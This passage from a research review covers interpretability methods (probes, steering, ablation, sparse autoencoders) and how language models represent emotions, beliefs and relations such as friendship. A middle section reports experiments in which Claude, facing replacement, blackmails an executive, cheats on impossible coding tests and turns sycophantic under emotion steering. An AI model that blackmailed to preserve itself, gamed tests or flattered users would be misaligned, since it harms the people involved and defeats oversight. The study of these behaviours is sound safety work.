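Researchers have built similar material for emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used 96 short clinical stories with no emotion words, sentimental phrases or descriptions of inner states, along with 96 neutral ones. Each emotion appears in three settings, so that grief over a death can be compared with grief over a lost career. A model that tracked only the topic would group grief over a death with other stories about bereavement. In *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), probes perfectly separated emotional stories from neutral ones in all six models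 tested, even in early layers, although the stories contained no emotion words. But early layers have combined relatively little information across a passage, so a perfect score there could mean that the probes are relying on the choice of ordinary words.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that this worry is realistic. It re-examined the method of a study of emotions in the chatbot Claude, in which the story writer was told not to name the emotion. A story about desperation can follow that rule and still describe a man who is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, in words that often occur near "desperate". Static word vectors assign each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The paper averaged these vectors over such stories, and the averages were enough to identify emotions, even on new topics and with the emotion's name banned. The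 averages can't represent who did what to whom, so passing the test does not require a concept of emotion in any strong sense.

Stories of friendship without the word "friend" would have the same weakness, because they would be full of visits, jokes and secrets. One remedy is to write two stories that use the same words but swap the characters' roles. In one, Ana tells Ben and Carl that she is ill, Ben keeps it to himself, and Carl tells a newspaper for money. In the other, Ben and Carl change places. Each word appears equally often in both stories, so a method that only counts words must give them the same score. A probe that can tell in which story Ben is Ana's friend must rely on how the model has connected the words.

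The probe might still have learned only that people who keep secrets are friends. To rule that out, researchers can train it on secrets and loans, then test it on hospital visits. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied a strict version of this test to mathematics, training a probe on statements about which objects are examples of various structures and testing it on a structure left out of training. A probe trained only on word counts scored 0.58 when a single example was held out and 0.20 when a whole structure was held out, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The study also compared true and false statements about the same object, so that identifying the object would not help the probe. Researchers can do the same here by using the same Ben throughout, because the probe should respond only to his relationship with Ana, not to any kindness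 he shows everyone.

### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A direction that passes all of these checks shows only that friendship is readable. To test whether the model also uses it, researchers can steer the model by adding some multiple α of the direction:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

If researchers do this near the end of the swindler's story, a model that uses the direction to represent the relation should predict that the swindler will return the money. If the model only writes "friend" more often, they have found a direction for the word rather than the relation.

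Steering can fail even when the model uses the concept. A large α may produce activations that no real text produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose estimates of a numerical distribution lie along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from one estimate to another led to predictions that fitted neither, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found structures with two coordinates that could be changed independently. If friendship is like this, closeness and length of acquaintance might need separate adjustments, and a single "friendship direction" would mix them.

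*Ablation* removes something and measures the damage. To remove a probe's direction, researchers scale it to length 1, call it *ŵ*, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) remove a feature of a sparse autoencoder by setting its strength to zero and rebuilding the activation from the other features. They compare the result with the activation rebuilt from all the features, because the autoencoder's own errors would otherwise look like effects of the removal.

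Researchers also need to know how much damage any removal of that size would do. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigned labels to groups of arbitrary words, and Gemma-2-2B had to give the right label. They used only examples the model normally got right. Accuracy fell to 18.4 percent after they removed nine features that were active throughout the task, but averaged 93.6 percent when they removed nine other features of similar frequency and strength. This is good evidence that the model was using the first nine features, though it doesn't show that each one was necessary.

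The same study found that a feature seldom has a single, consistent effect on the output. Effects were especially scattered for features involved in copying or following rules from the prompt, since the right output depends on the prompt. For example, if Ana's friend is Ben in one story and Carl in another, a feature that helps the model track friendship should make "Ben" more likely in the first and "Carl" more likely in the second when someone comes to visit Ana. Such a feature may have no fixed list of promoted words. A search that relies on Neuronpedia's lists of promoted words is therefore more likely to find features for words, and could miss a feature for the relation.

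### When removing a direction removes nothing

A small effect from ablation is often not evidence that a model can do without a concept, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains. Suppose a network stores the answer *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy. If later layers also use the second copy, the model is unaffected, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never needed *y*. The model fails if later layers use the first copy, even though the second is still there.

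Jiang trained small networks on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits so far contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang fitted a linear probe, removed its direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the first in every case checked, so removing one direction had not removed the information. Jiang then repeated this cycle until no linear probe beat chance or 100 rounds had passed. This repeated procedure is also a basic method of *concept erasure*.

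The result reversed the first conclusion by showing that the networks had depended on the information. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by less than 5 percent. Removing the whole set reduced it by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4 percent. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, but training a new probe after an ablation takes little compute, and an experiment on friendship would be hard to interpret without it.

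One network was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was correct 51.4 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50, yet the network still solved its task. The network therefore still contained the answer, even though no linear probe could find it at that layer.

### Codes that a linear probe can't read

A network can hold information that linear methods miss. Suppose everyone in a town is friends with all the supporters of their own football team and no one else, and a network records each person's team as 1 or −1. Two friends give the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and two people who aren't friends give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear probe of the kind described above assigns every pair a 50 percent chance of being friends. But the product of the two activations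 is always 1 for friends and −1 for people who aren't.

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, can learn to multiply them. But then it isn't clear whether the original network represented friendship, or only teams, with the probe working out the rest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve everything in the text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. It could learn friendship from the activations of a model with no such concept, just as a new model could learn it from the text.

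Their remedy is a *control task* with random answers. For friendship, researchers could choose 200 pairs of names, use each pair in several stories, and label each pair "friends" or "not friends" by tossing a coin, whatever happens in the stories. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which names got which label. *Selectivity* compares its accuracy on the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

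Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that identified each word's part of speech. For the control, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe got 97.2 percent right on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes scored about the same on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved nearly all of its score by memorising. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe has relied on spurious features.

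Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26 points). The first layer made it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so control-task accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes, but it isn't a pure measure of how much the probe learned by itself.

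Control tasks guard against finding a concept that isn't there, but not against missing one that is. A linear probe could be very selective and still miss the friendships in the football town. Researchers who want to show that a concept is absent therefore face a dilemma, because a weak probe may miss the concept and a strong one may construct it.

Linear methods also differ in what they detect. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tested a new kind of linear probe on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The probe found that both models linearly represented relations between pieces of text, such as a change of tense, that previous methods had missed. A researcher using only the older methods would have wrongly reported that these relations were absent.

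### Why a dictionary may have no entry for friendship

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled stories, but they are trained to rebuild activations from few features, not to give each human concept its own feature. With a large dictionary, a broad concept can split into narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Friendship might similarly split into features for friendships between schoolmates, old soldiers and people who exchange letters.

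A general feature may also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Tian and colleagues describe how a mathematics feature can stay inactive on passages about algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. This is called *absorption*, and it lets the autoencoder use one feature where it would otherwise use two. A friendship feature affected by absorption might respond to close friendships between neighbours or colleagues but not to childhood friendships. Researchers who tested it only on childhood friendships would wrongly conclude that the model had no friendship feature.

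*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. If the training text contained friendship only where it also contained trust, the dictionary might have one entry for both. Adding stories about friends who no longer trust each other would help, but researchers would have to think of adding them.

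A sparse autoencoder that performs well may not have found the model's own concepts either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of some autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. When researchers used the five most helpful features to classify text, these partly random autoencoders scored only 3 to 8 percent below fully trained ones. So even if a few features can predict friendship, that is weak evidence that they correspond to anything in the model.

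In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues offer a deeper explanation for some of these failures. They argue that many concepts form *manifolds*, curved surfaces with only a few dimensions, which single directions describe poorly. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, years, ages, temperatures and colours all lay on such surfaces. Ideally, a small group of features would together cover a whole surface, but the autoencoders they tested spread each surface across many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, which made them active for every tenth year.

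Friendship also varies by degree, from acquaintances to people who would risk their lives for each other, and in other respects such as age and equality. If a model represents friendship as a surface, each feature may cover only one patch. Researchers would then learn little about the whole from any one feature, and removing a patch would leave the rest intact. Bhalla and colleagues add that there can be many equally good ways to divide a surface into patches, which could explain part of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found between dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues recovered colours, temperatures and political bias by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they regard this method as an unreliable workaround. Nobody has yet shown that friendship forms such a surface.

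Interference between features causes a different problem. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between features *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij}=(d_i\cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where the first factor measures how far the directions overlap and the second is the average product of the features' strengths. Suppose the directions for friendship and for kinship have an overlap of 0.3. If both features have strength 2 on 1 percent of tokens and are never active together otherwise, the interference is 0.3 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.012.

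Average interference can be low even when interference is severe on a few tokens. If friendship and kinship occur together, each at strength 20, on only 0.01 percent of tokens, the average is again 0.3 × 0.0001 × 400 = 0.012, but on those tokens each feature distorts readings of the other. A friendship detector could look reliable on ordinary text but give false readings on a family saga. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report how often two features coincide separately from how strong they are when they do. Their main experiments used Pythia-160M and concern the features that autoencoders find, which may differ from those the model uses.

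### What would count as evidence of absence

Behavioural tests don't require researchers to know where in a model to look for a concept. Researchers can give the model the role-swap stories and ask whom Ana will trust next time. If it answers correctly across new names, acts and settings, it can draw the distinction, whatever method it uses. If it fails, the prompt may have been confusing, the model may have the concept but not apply it, or it may be concealing what it can do.

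A failure also covers only the kinds of story in the test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-way questions and gets 50 percent right. The usual margin of error is about 3 points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.031$$

The researchers can then be fairly confident that the model's true accuracy on such questions is below 54 percent. But this result is no evidence about stories in a different style, or about how the same model would do after a little more training. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that probes and behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction but generally can't show that it doesn't.

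How fast a model learns a concept is another kind of evidence. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a general rule should take fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary answers. As they expected, selectivity on parts of speech improved when they cut the training set for their probes from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400. But on a harder task, finding which words in a sentence depend on which, accuracy on the real task also fell significantly. So slow learning can mean that a concept is difficult, even if the activations contain the information needed to learn it.

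The comparison should be with an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty, as in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. Let *n*_friend be the number of labelled stories a model needs to reach 90 percent accuracy on friendship, and *n*_arbitrary the number it needs for an invented relation that follows no human pattern. The saving is

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{arbitrary}}}{n_{\text{friend}}}$$

If a model needs 25 stories to learn friendship and 400 to learn the invented relation, *S* is 16, and the model probably already had most of what friendship requires. If *S* is close to 1, its previous training helped little. Measuring *S* tests more directly than a probe whether a model could rebuild an excluded concept. But a high *S* doesn't show that the model already had the concept, since it may have built it quickly from its concepts of promises, visits and grief. A low *S* depends on the training method,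 and a better method might need fewer stories.

The strongest realistic case for absence would combine these tests. Linear and nonlinear probes would do no better at any layer than they do on a network with random weights, the model would perform at chance under many prompts, and it would take about as long to learn friendship as an invented relation. Researchers would also need to run the same tests on an ordinary language model, as a positive control, to confirm that the tests detect friendship there. If the tests miss friendship in a model trained on novels, their failure to find it in another model is weak evidence that it is absent.

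Even if the control succeeds, tests that detect friendship in an ordinary model could miss it in a model trained on filtered text. The ordinary model learned from people who constantly name and discuss friendship, so its version of the concept may be easy for researchers to recognise. The filtered model might instead track the forty unfamiliar quantities from the earlier example. Behaviour and learning speed would then be better evidence, because neither requires researchers to guess the concept's form in advance.

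## Where social concepts are found in current language models

Social concepts would be easiest to remove from a model if they were all in one part that did nothing else. A developer could then delete that part and leave the model's knowledge of physics intact. Most of the evidence on whether current models are organised this way comes from research on emotions and theory of mind.

### A direction for each of 171 emotions

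Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model at the time. They started with 171 emotion words, many of them for feelings about other people, such as "embarrassed", "jealous", "grateful" and "vengeful". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics (such as two friends applying for the same job, or a neighbour wanting to install a fence), about 205,000 stories in total. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought.

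The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average for all 171 emotions from the average for that emotion's stories, a variant of the difference-of-means method. To reduce differences unrelated to emotion, such as whether a text is about programming or history, they then ran unemotional dialogues through the model, found the directions that accounted for the most variance in its activations, and removed enough of them from each vector to cover half of that variance. The main findings also held without this step.

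The vectors alone are weak evidence that Claude has concepts of emotion, because averages of static word vectors can also tell such stories apart, as *World Properties without World Models* showed. A more demanding test changed a single digit in a user's message. The user writes cheerfully that the pain has gone after some Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version, which is safe, and 8,000 mg in the other, which can kill. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. The words are otherwise identical, so a method that only averages word meanings would give nearly the same result for both messages.

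The arrangement of the vectors resembles the way psychologists often describe human emotions, in terms of *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). The direction along which the vectors differed most, accounting for 26 percent of the variance, ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Another, accounting for 15 percent, separated serene states from agitated or playful ones. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, positions along the first direction had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and positions along the other had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising and thought that a simple model of word similarity might give the same picture. The 171 vectors are therefore far from independent. Those for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and a developer who deleted "embarrassed" would probably also damage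 the vectors for similar emotions.

### From the wording to the person

In early layers the vectors mostly reflect the emotional tone of nearby words, and in later layers they reflect the meaning of the passage. When a user reported *not* feeling an emotion, early layers responded to the emotion word much as if the user did feel it, but by the late layers the response had fallen almost to zero. In another test, a user said that a ten-year marriage had been either "hard" or "good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers barely distinguished the two descriptions of the party, but later layers did, and just before Claude's reply the "happy" vector was considerably stronger in the version with the good marriage.

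The model can also attach an emotion to a particular person. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions and were then mentioned again. When a passage referred back to a calm friend with a word such as "her", the vector for calm was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Because "her" has no emotional tone, the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text. Linking an emotion to a person is much closer to a social concept than responding to sad or cheerful words is.

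In conversations, the model represented the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other party's along a second set, nearly at right angles to the first. It used the same two sets whether the speaker was the user, Claude, or a character called simply "Person 1" or "Person 2". The vectors from the stories were closer to the speaker's set, so a developer who removed only the story vectors could leave the model with its representation of the other party's emotions, which is the one a manipulator would need.

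Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a persistent emotional state, a signal that would mark a speaker's mood at every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. They trained a classifier to identify 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue, including some where the speaker concealed the emotion. On new dialogues, it was right between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind, compared with 7 percent for random guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so they concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. If a persistent state exists, it may take a nonlinear form. Alternatively, the model may infer a mood from the earlier text only when it becomes relevant. In that case, there would be no stored record of a person's feelings to delete, and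 an erasure method would have to block every way the model could infer them.

### Steering towards desperation and calm

The emotion vectors affect what Claude does as well as what it can recognise. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating chess players get from wins and losses. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

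They then tested blackmail in a version of the simulation Skladany describes, with Claude as the email assistant that could expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, to see whether it would cheat (*reward hacking*). In one task, it had to add up a long list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. It could cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, checking a few of them, and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

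| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5 percent as long as a typical residual-stream vector at that layer. Increasing the strength of steering with "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating across seven programming tasks from about 5 to about 70 percent. The same increase with "calm" lowered it from about 65 to about 10 percent.

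Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasantness in general does not explain these results. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model then showed few moral reservations. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that many other representations must contribute to behaviour this complex.

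Steering away from calm produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." But when the researchers steered towards desperation in the list task, the model cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, warns that training a model not to express emotions might leave the representations in place and teach the model to conceal them.

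In the blackmail experiment, the "desperate" vector was active while Claude read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep quiet, and again when Claude was deciding to threaten the executive. So the direction that helps Claude understand another person's desperation also helps push it into exploiting that person, and deleting it would affect both. But steering Claude slightly towards calm stopped the blackmail, even though Claude could still read about the affair and presumably still understood why the executive wanted it kept secret. At least in this scenario, developers could prevent the manipulation without removing the knowledge that made it possible.

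### Warmth and flattery on one direction

The researchers scored Claude's replies to users with implausible beliefs for needless harshness and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of the truth. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher.

One user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that people remember coincidences and forget misses and proposed sealing a dated painting with a witness. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint sunrises. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly.

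The "loving" vector rose substantially just before Claude's reply in all eight conversations in one test, including when the user had lost a job after fifteen years or was ignoring chest pains. It is therefore not limited to flattery, and seems to be part of how Claude prepares a caring answer. Suppose that a strength *z* along this direction adds *az* to the warmth of a reply and *bz* to its flattery, with *a* and *b* both positive. Any change in *z* that lowers flattery then also lowers warmth. To reduce flattery without changing warmth, a developer would need to combine this direction with another that affects the two in a different proportion.

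Such a direction may exist, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories and "loving" could be a blend of several finer features, perhaps including one for approval and one for concern. The experiment shows only that this vector affects both. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree honestly but warmly, which assumes that a model can be warm without flattering. Still, anyone who proposes removing social concepts to prevent manipulation has to explain how to tell the manipulative uses of a concept from the kind ones, and the "loving" vector, the most obvious tool for this, did not separate them. The apparent success with calm has the same problem, since the steering that stopped the blackmail also made Claude more inclined to flatter.

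These representations seem to come mainly from the first stage of training, on ordinary text. The researchers applied the same vectors to Claude before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The vectors' activity in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The later training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The researchers used one set of vectors for both versions, which assumes that the later training did not change the directions themselves. Still, the result fits the view that developers who adjust only the assistant's manner inherit its emotion concepts from the training text.

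### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The standard test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, a reader must keep Sally's belief separate from the facts.

By 2024, researchers could read such beliefs from a model's activations. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang in which linear probes recovered what a character believed, and steering along the probes' directions changed the model's answers about beliefs. Also in 2024, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots build an internal model of the user, including age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their probes identified these characteristics almost perfectly in the original tests and with an average accuracy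 of 80 percent in real conversations, improving as a conversation went on. Altering this internal model changed the chatbot's behaviour. This is a mild version of what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, a system that learns about the person judging it without being asked to, but knowing a user's age and education is far from knowing which bad plan that user would approve.

Being able to read a belief from a model's activations doesn't show whether the model has mechanisms specifically for reasoning about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested this with three kinds of prompt. In the first, Alice sees a food truck and drives away before its owner moves it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it is moved. The third is a short Python program that stores a list under a second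 name and then changes the list. If the second name refers to a copy, it keeps the old values, but if it refers to the same list, its values change too. In all three cases the model has to work out whether something is out of date, but only the first involves a mind.

The researchers studied attention heads, the units within each attention step that copy information from earlier tokens. They ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on two matched prompts, replaced one head's output on the second prompt with its output from the first, and measured how much the answer shifted. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads to get a profile of which ones mattered. The heads that signalled whether the belief, picture or variable was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and later heads retrieved the corresponding answer. The profiles for signalling that something was out of date were very similar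 across the three kinds of prompt, with correlations of 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

Steering confirmed that the signal was largely shared. On questions about beliefs, a direction derived from belief stories moved the difference between the scores of the two possible answers by 20.9 units more than a random direction of the same length. A direction from photographs moved it by 23.2, and one from Python by 15.6. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker. On questions about code, the direction from beliefs had only 36 percent of the effect of the direction from code, so the signal is not exactly the same in all three tasks.

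In humans, the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that part of the brain is specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart in Qwen, though they say one could exist. They used only three story settings and one change per story, and did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

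This is discouraging for developers who want a model that can't track its overseers' beliefs. Disabling the heads that mark a belief as outdated would probably also make the model worse at following ordinary programs. And a system trained only on science and code, such as Hubinger's STEM AI, might develop much of the same mechanism without reading about people. It would still have to learn that people have beliefs and what causes them, but it would not have to learn from scratch how to keep outdated facts separate from current ones.

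### Claims that theory of mind is concentrated

Some results seem to conflict with this. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that changing as little as 0.001 percent of a model's weights can seriously damage its theory of mind. They estimated which weights most affected performance on false-belief tasks, excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining weights in that group with an average value. The average score of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 61.7 to 49.0 percent, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 66.9 to 43.4. Changing random weights had no such effect.

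If those weights stored the concept of a belief, a developer could remove it easily. Other results in the same paper make this unlikely. The altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. The weights affect how the models track word positions, which a reader needs in order to know who left the room before the marble moved. Scores also fell on control stories in which the character knows the truth. One version of Llama 3 8B improved on one type of false-belief question, from 87.5 to 96 percent, while its overall average dropped. The changes probably lowered scores by making the stories harder for the models to follow, without removing the concept of a belief.

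The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues tried changing many different numbers of weights in each model and reported the number that did the most harm. When they applied the method to Jamba, which doesn't use the same system for encoding position, its average score rose from 61.8 to 63.4 percent. They found no small set of weights that substantially damaged Jamba's theory of mind, though it did about as well on the tests as the models that had such a set.

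In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind relies on the same mechanisms as pragmatic understanding, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, and a listener who can't represent wishes will miss the request. Across 48 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, scores on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated at 0.68 with scores on 16 pragmatic ones. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on grammar and simple inference did.

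Better models tend to be better at everything, so the researchers also intervened in 20 of the models. They looked for units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose activity differed between stories that require theory of mind and control stories that don't. In one pair, Ben rejects an offer of one euro that was really a computer glitch. The target question is what Ben believes about the other player, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. The researchers set the most selective units, at most 1 percent of the total, to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of unselective units.

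Removing the selective units damaged both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than removing unselective ones did. On the statistical scale the researchers used, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than in the comparison, and pragmatics performance fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. These estimates imply that roughly three-quarters of the damage came from removing that many units, whatever they represented. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units produced more damage than the comparison, and the results did not establish that pragmatic understanding suffered more than grammar did. The selected units also mattered for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what is where as a text goes on.

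Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right. The evidence gives little support to a self-contained region for social reasoning. If the sharing is real, a model without theory of mind would also misread hints and irony, and its users would have to state requests that people normally imply.

### A belief, or the word "thinks"

Models may also represent part of theory of mind in a form tied to particular words. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of the false-belief story. In half of them, the main character sees the object move and so has a true belief. In both the true-belief and false-belief versions, the final sentence mentions either the belief ("thinks the book is in the…") or only an action ("goes to get the book from the…").

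They first checked that the test stories did not appear in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They then followed the models through training. OLMo 2 scored above 80 percent on a grammar test after seeing 0.05 percent of its training text. It needed 12.5 percent of the text to do better than chance on false beliefs, and its false-belief score then fluctuated while its grammar score stayed stable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the first stage of training.

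| Parameters | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

When the sentence uses "thinks" and the character's belief is false, the largest model is nearly perfect. But when the sentence uses "thinks" and the character has watched the object move, the model usually names the old location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to how people use the verb. Someone who knows that the book is in the box would normally say that Alex *knows* it is there, so "Alex thinks" often implies that Alex is wrong. The larger models appear to have learned this implication so well that they can follow it even when the story contradicts it.

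To test this, the researchers subtracted activations for "goes" sentences from those for matching "thinks" sentences and used the difference to steer the 7-billion-parameter chat version. Adding the difference to the activations for "goes" sentences in layers 10 to 12 improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true ones. It therefore pushed the model towards answering with the old location whether or not the character had seen the move. The word "thinks" may trigger something like the signal that Sahin and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models.

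Deleting this direction would lower the model's score on the usual false-belief test, and a developer might then report that the model had lost its theory of mind. The same deletion could improve its answers about true beliefs. Tests of exclusion therefore need both true-belief and false-belief stories, since a model with a sound concept of belief should get both right, however the question is worded.

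### Friends, rivals and relatives

Friendship is a relation between two people, and very little research has looked for such relations inside language models. Lan and colleagues matched groups of features across models, including one for people and their roles, but a feature for "uncle" or "colleague" need not encode whose uncle or colleague someone is. The friendship entries on Neuronpedia seem mostly to track words rather than the relation itself.

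Most work on relationships between characters studies what models write. *where is this relationship going?* (2020) introduced 1,250 short narratives, each about two people, to test whether systems could follow how a relationship develops. *SymbolicThought* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compiled 160 types of interpersonal relationship and the logic that connects them (if Ana is Ben's mother, Ben must be Ana's child). It also introduced a tool for correcting language models' accounts of who is related to whom, which often contradict themselves. These contradictions suggest that models don't always represent a story's relationships consistently, but neither project examined activations.

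The nearest research on internal representations concerns relations between words. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear probes to identify the relation between two words, using 1,000 pairs for each of several relations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy averaged 91 percent across layers for opposites such as "happy" and "sad", and 72 percent for synonyms. The information was spread through the middle of the network rather than concentrated in one layer. When a pair ran from the general word to the specific one, as in "dog" and "beagle", removing a few features was enough to stop the probe from detecting the relation. When a pair ran from specific to general, as in "dog" and "animal", the relation was much harder to suppress, apparently because the model encoded it redundantly. Diera and Scherp measured these effects only on the probe,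 so the results don't show how the model itself would behave.

Relations between people are probably harder to locate. A dog is always an animal, but Ana and Ben can fall out halfway through a story, and the model then has to revise how it represents them. No published study seems to have found where a model represents friendship, rivalry or kinship and then intervened to test whether the model uses that representation. Friendship may draw on the components that track emotions, beliefs and entities, so removing it would damage parts the model uses for many other tasks. Or it may have its own compact representation that nobody has looked for. Researchers could test this by applying the method Sahin and colleagues used to the role-swap stories about Ana's secret. They could move one head's output at a time from the story in which Ben keeps the secret to the one in which Carl does, and record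 which heads change the model's prediction of whom Ana trusts next. They could then check whether the same heads matter in a story without people, such as one about which of two sensors is reliable.

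## Removing a concept from a trained model

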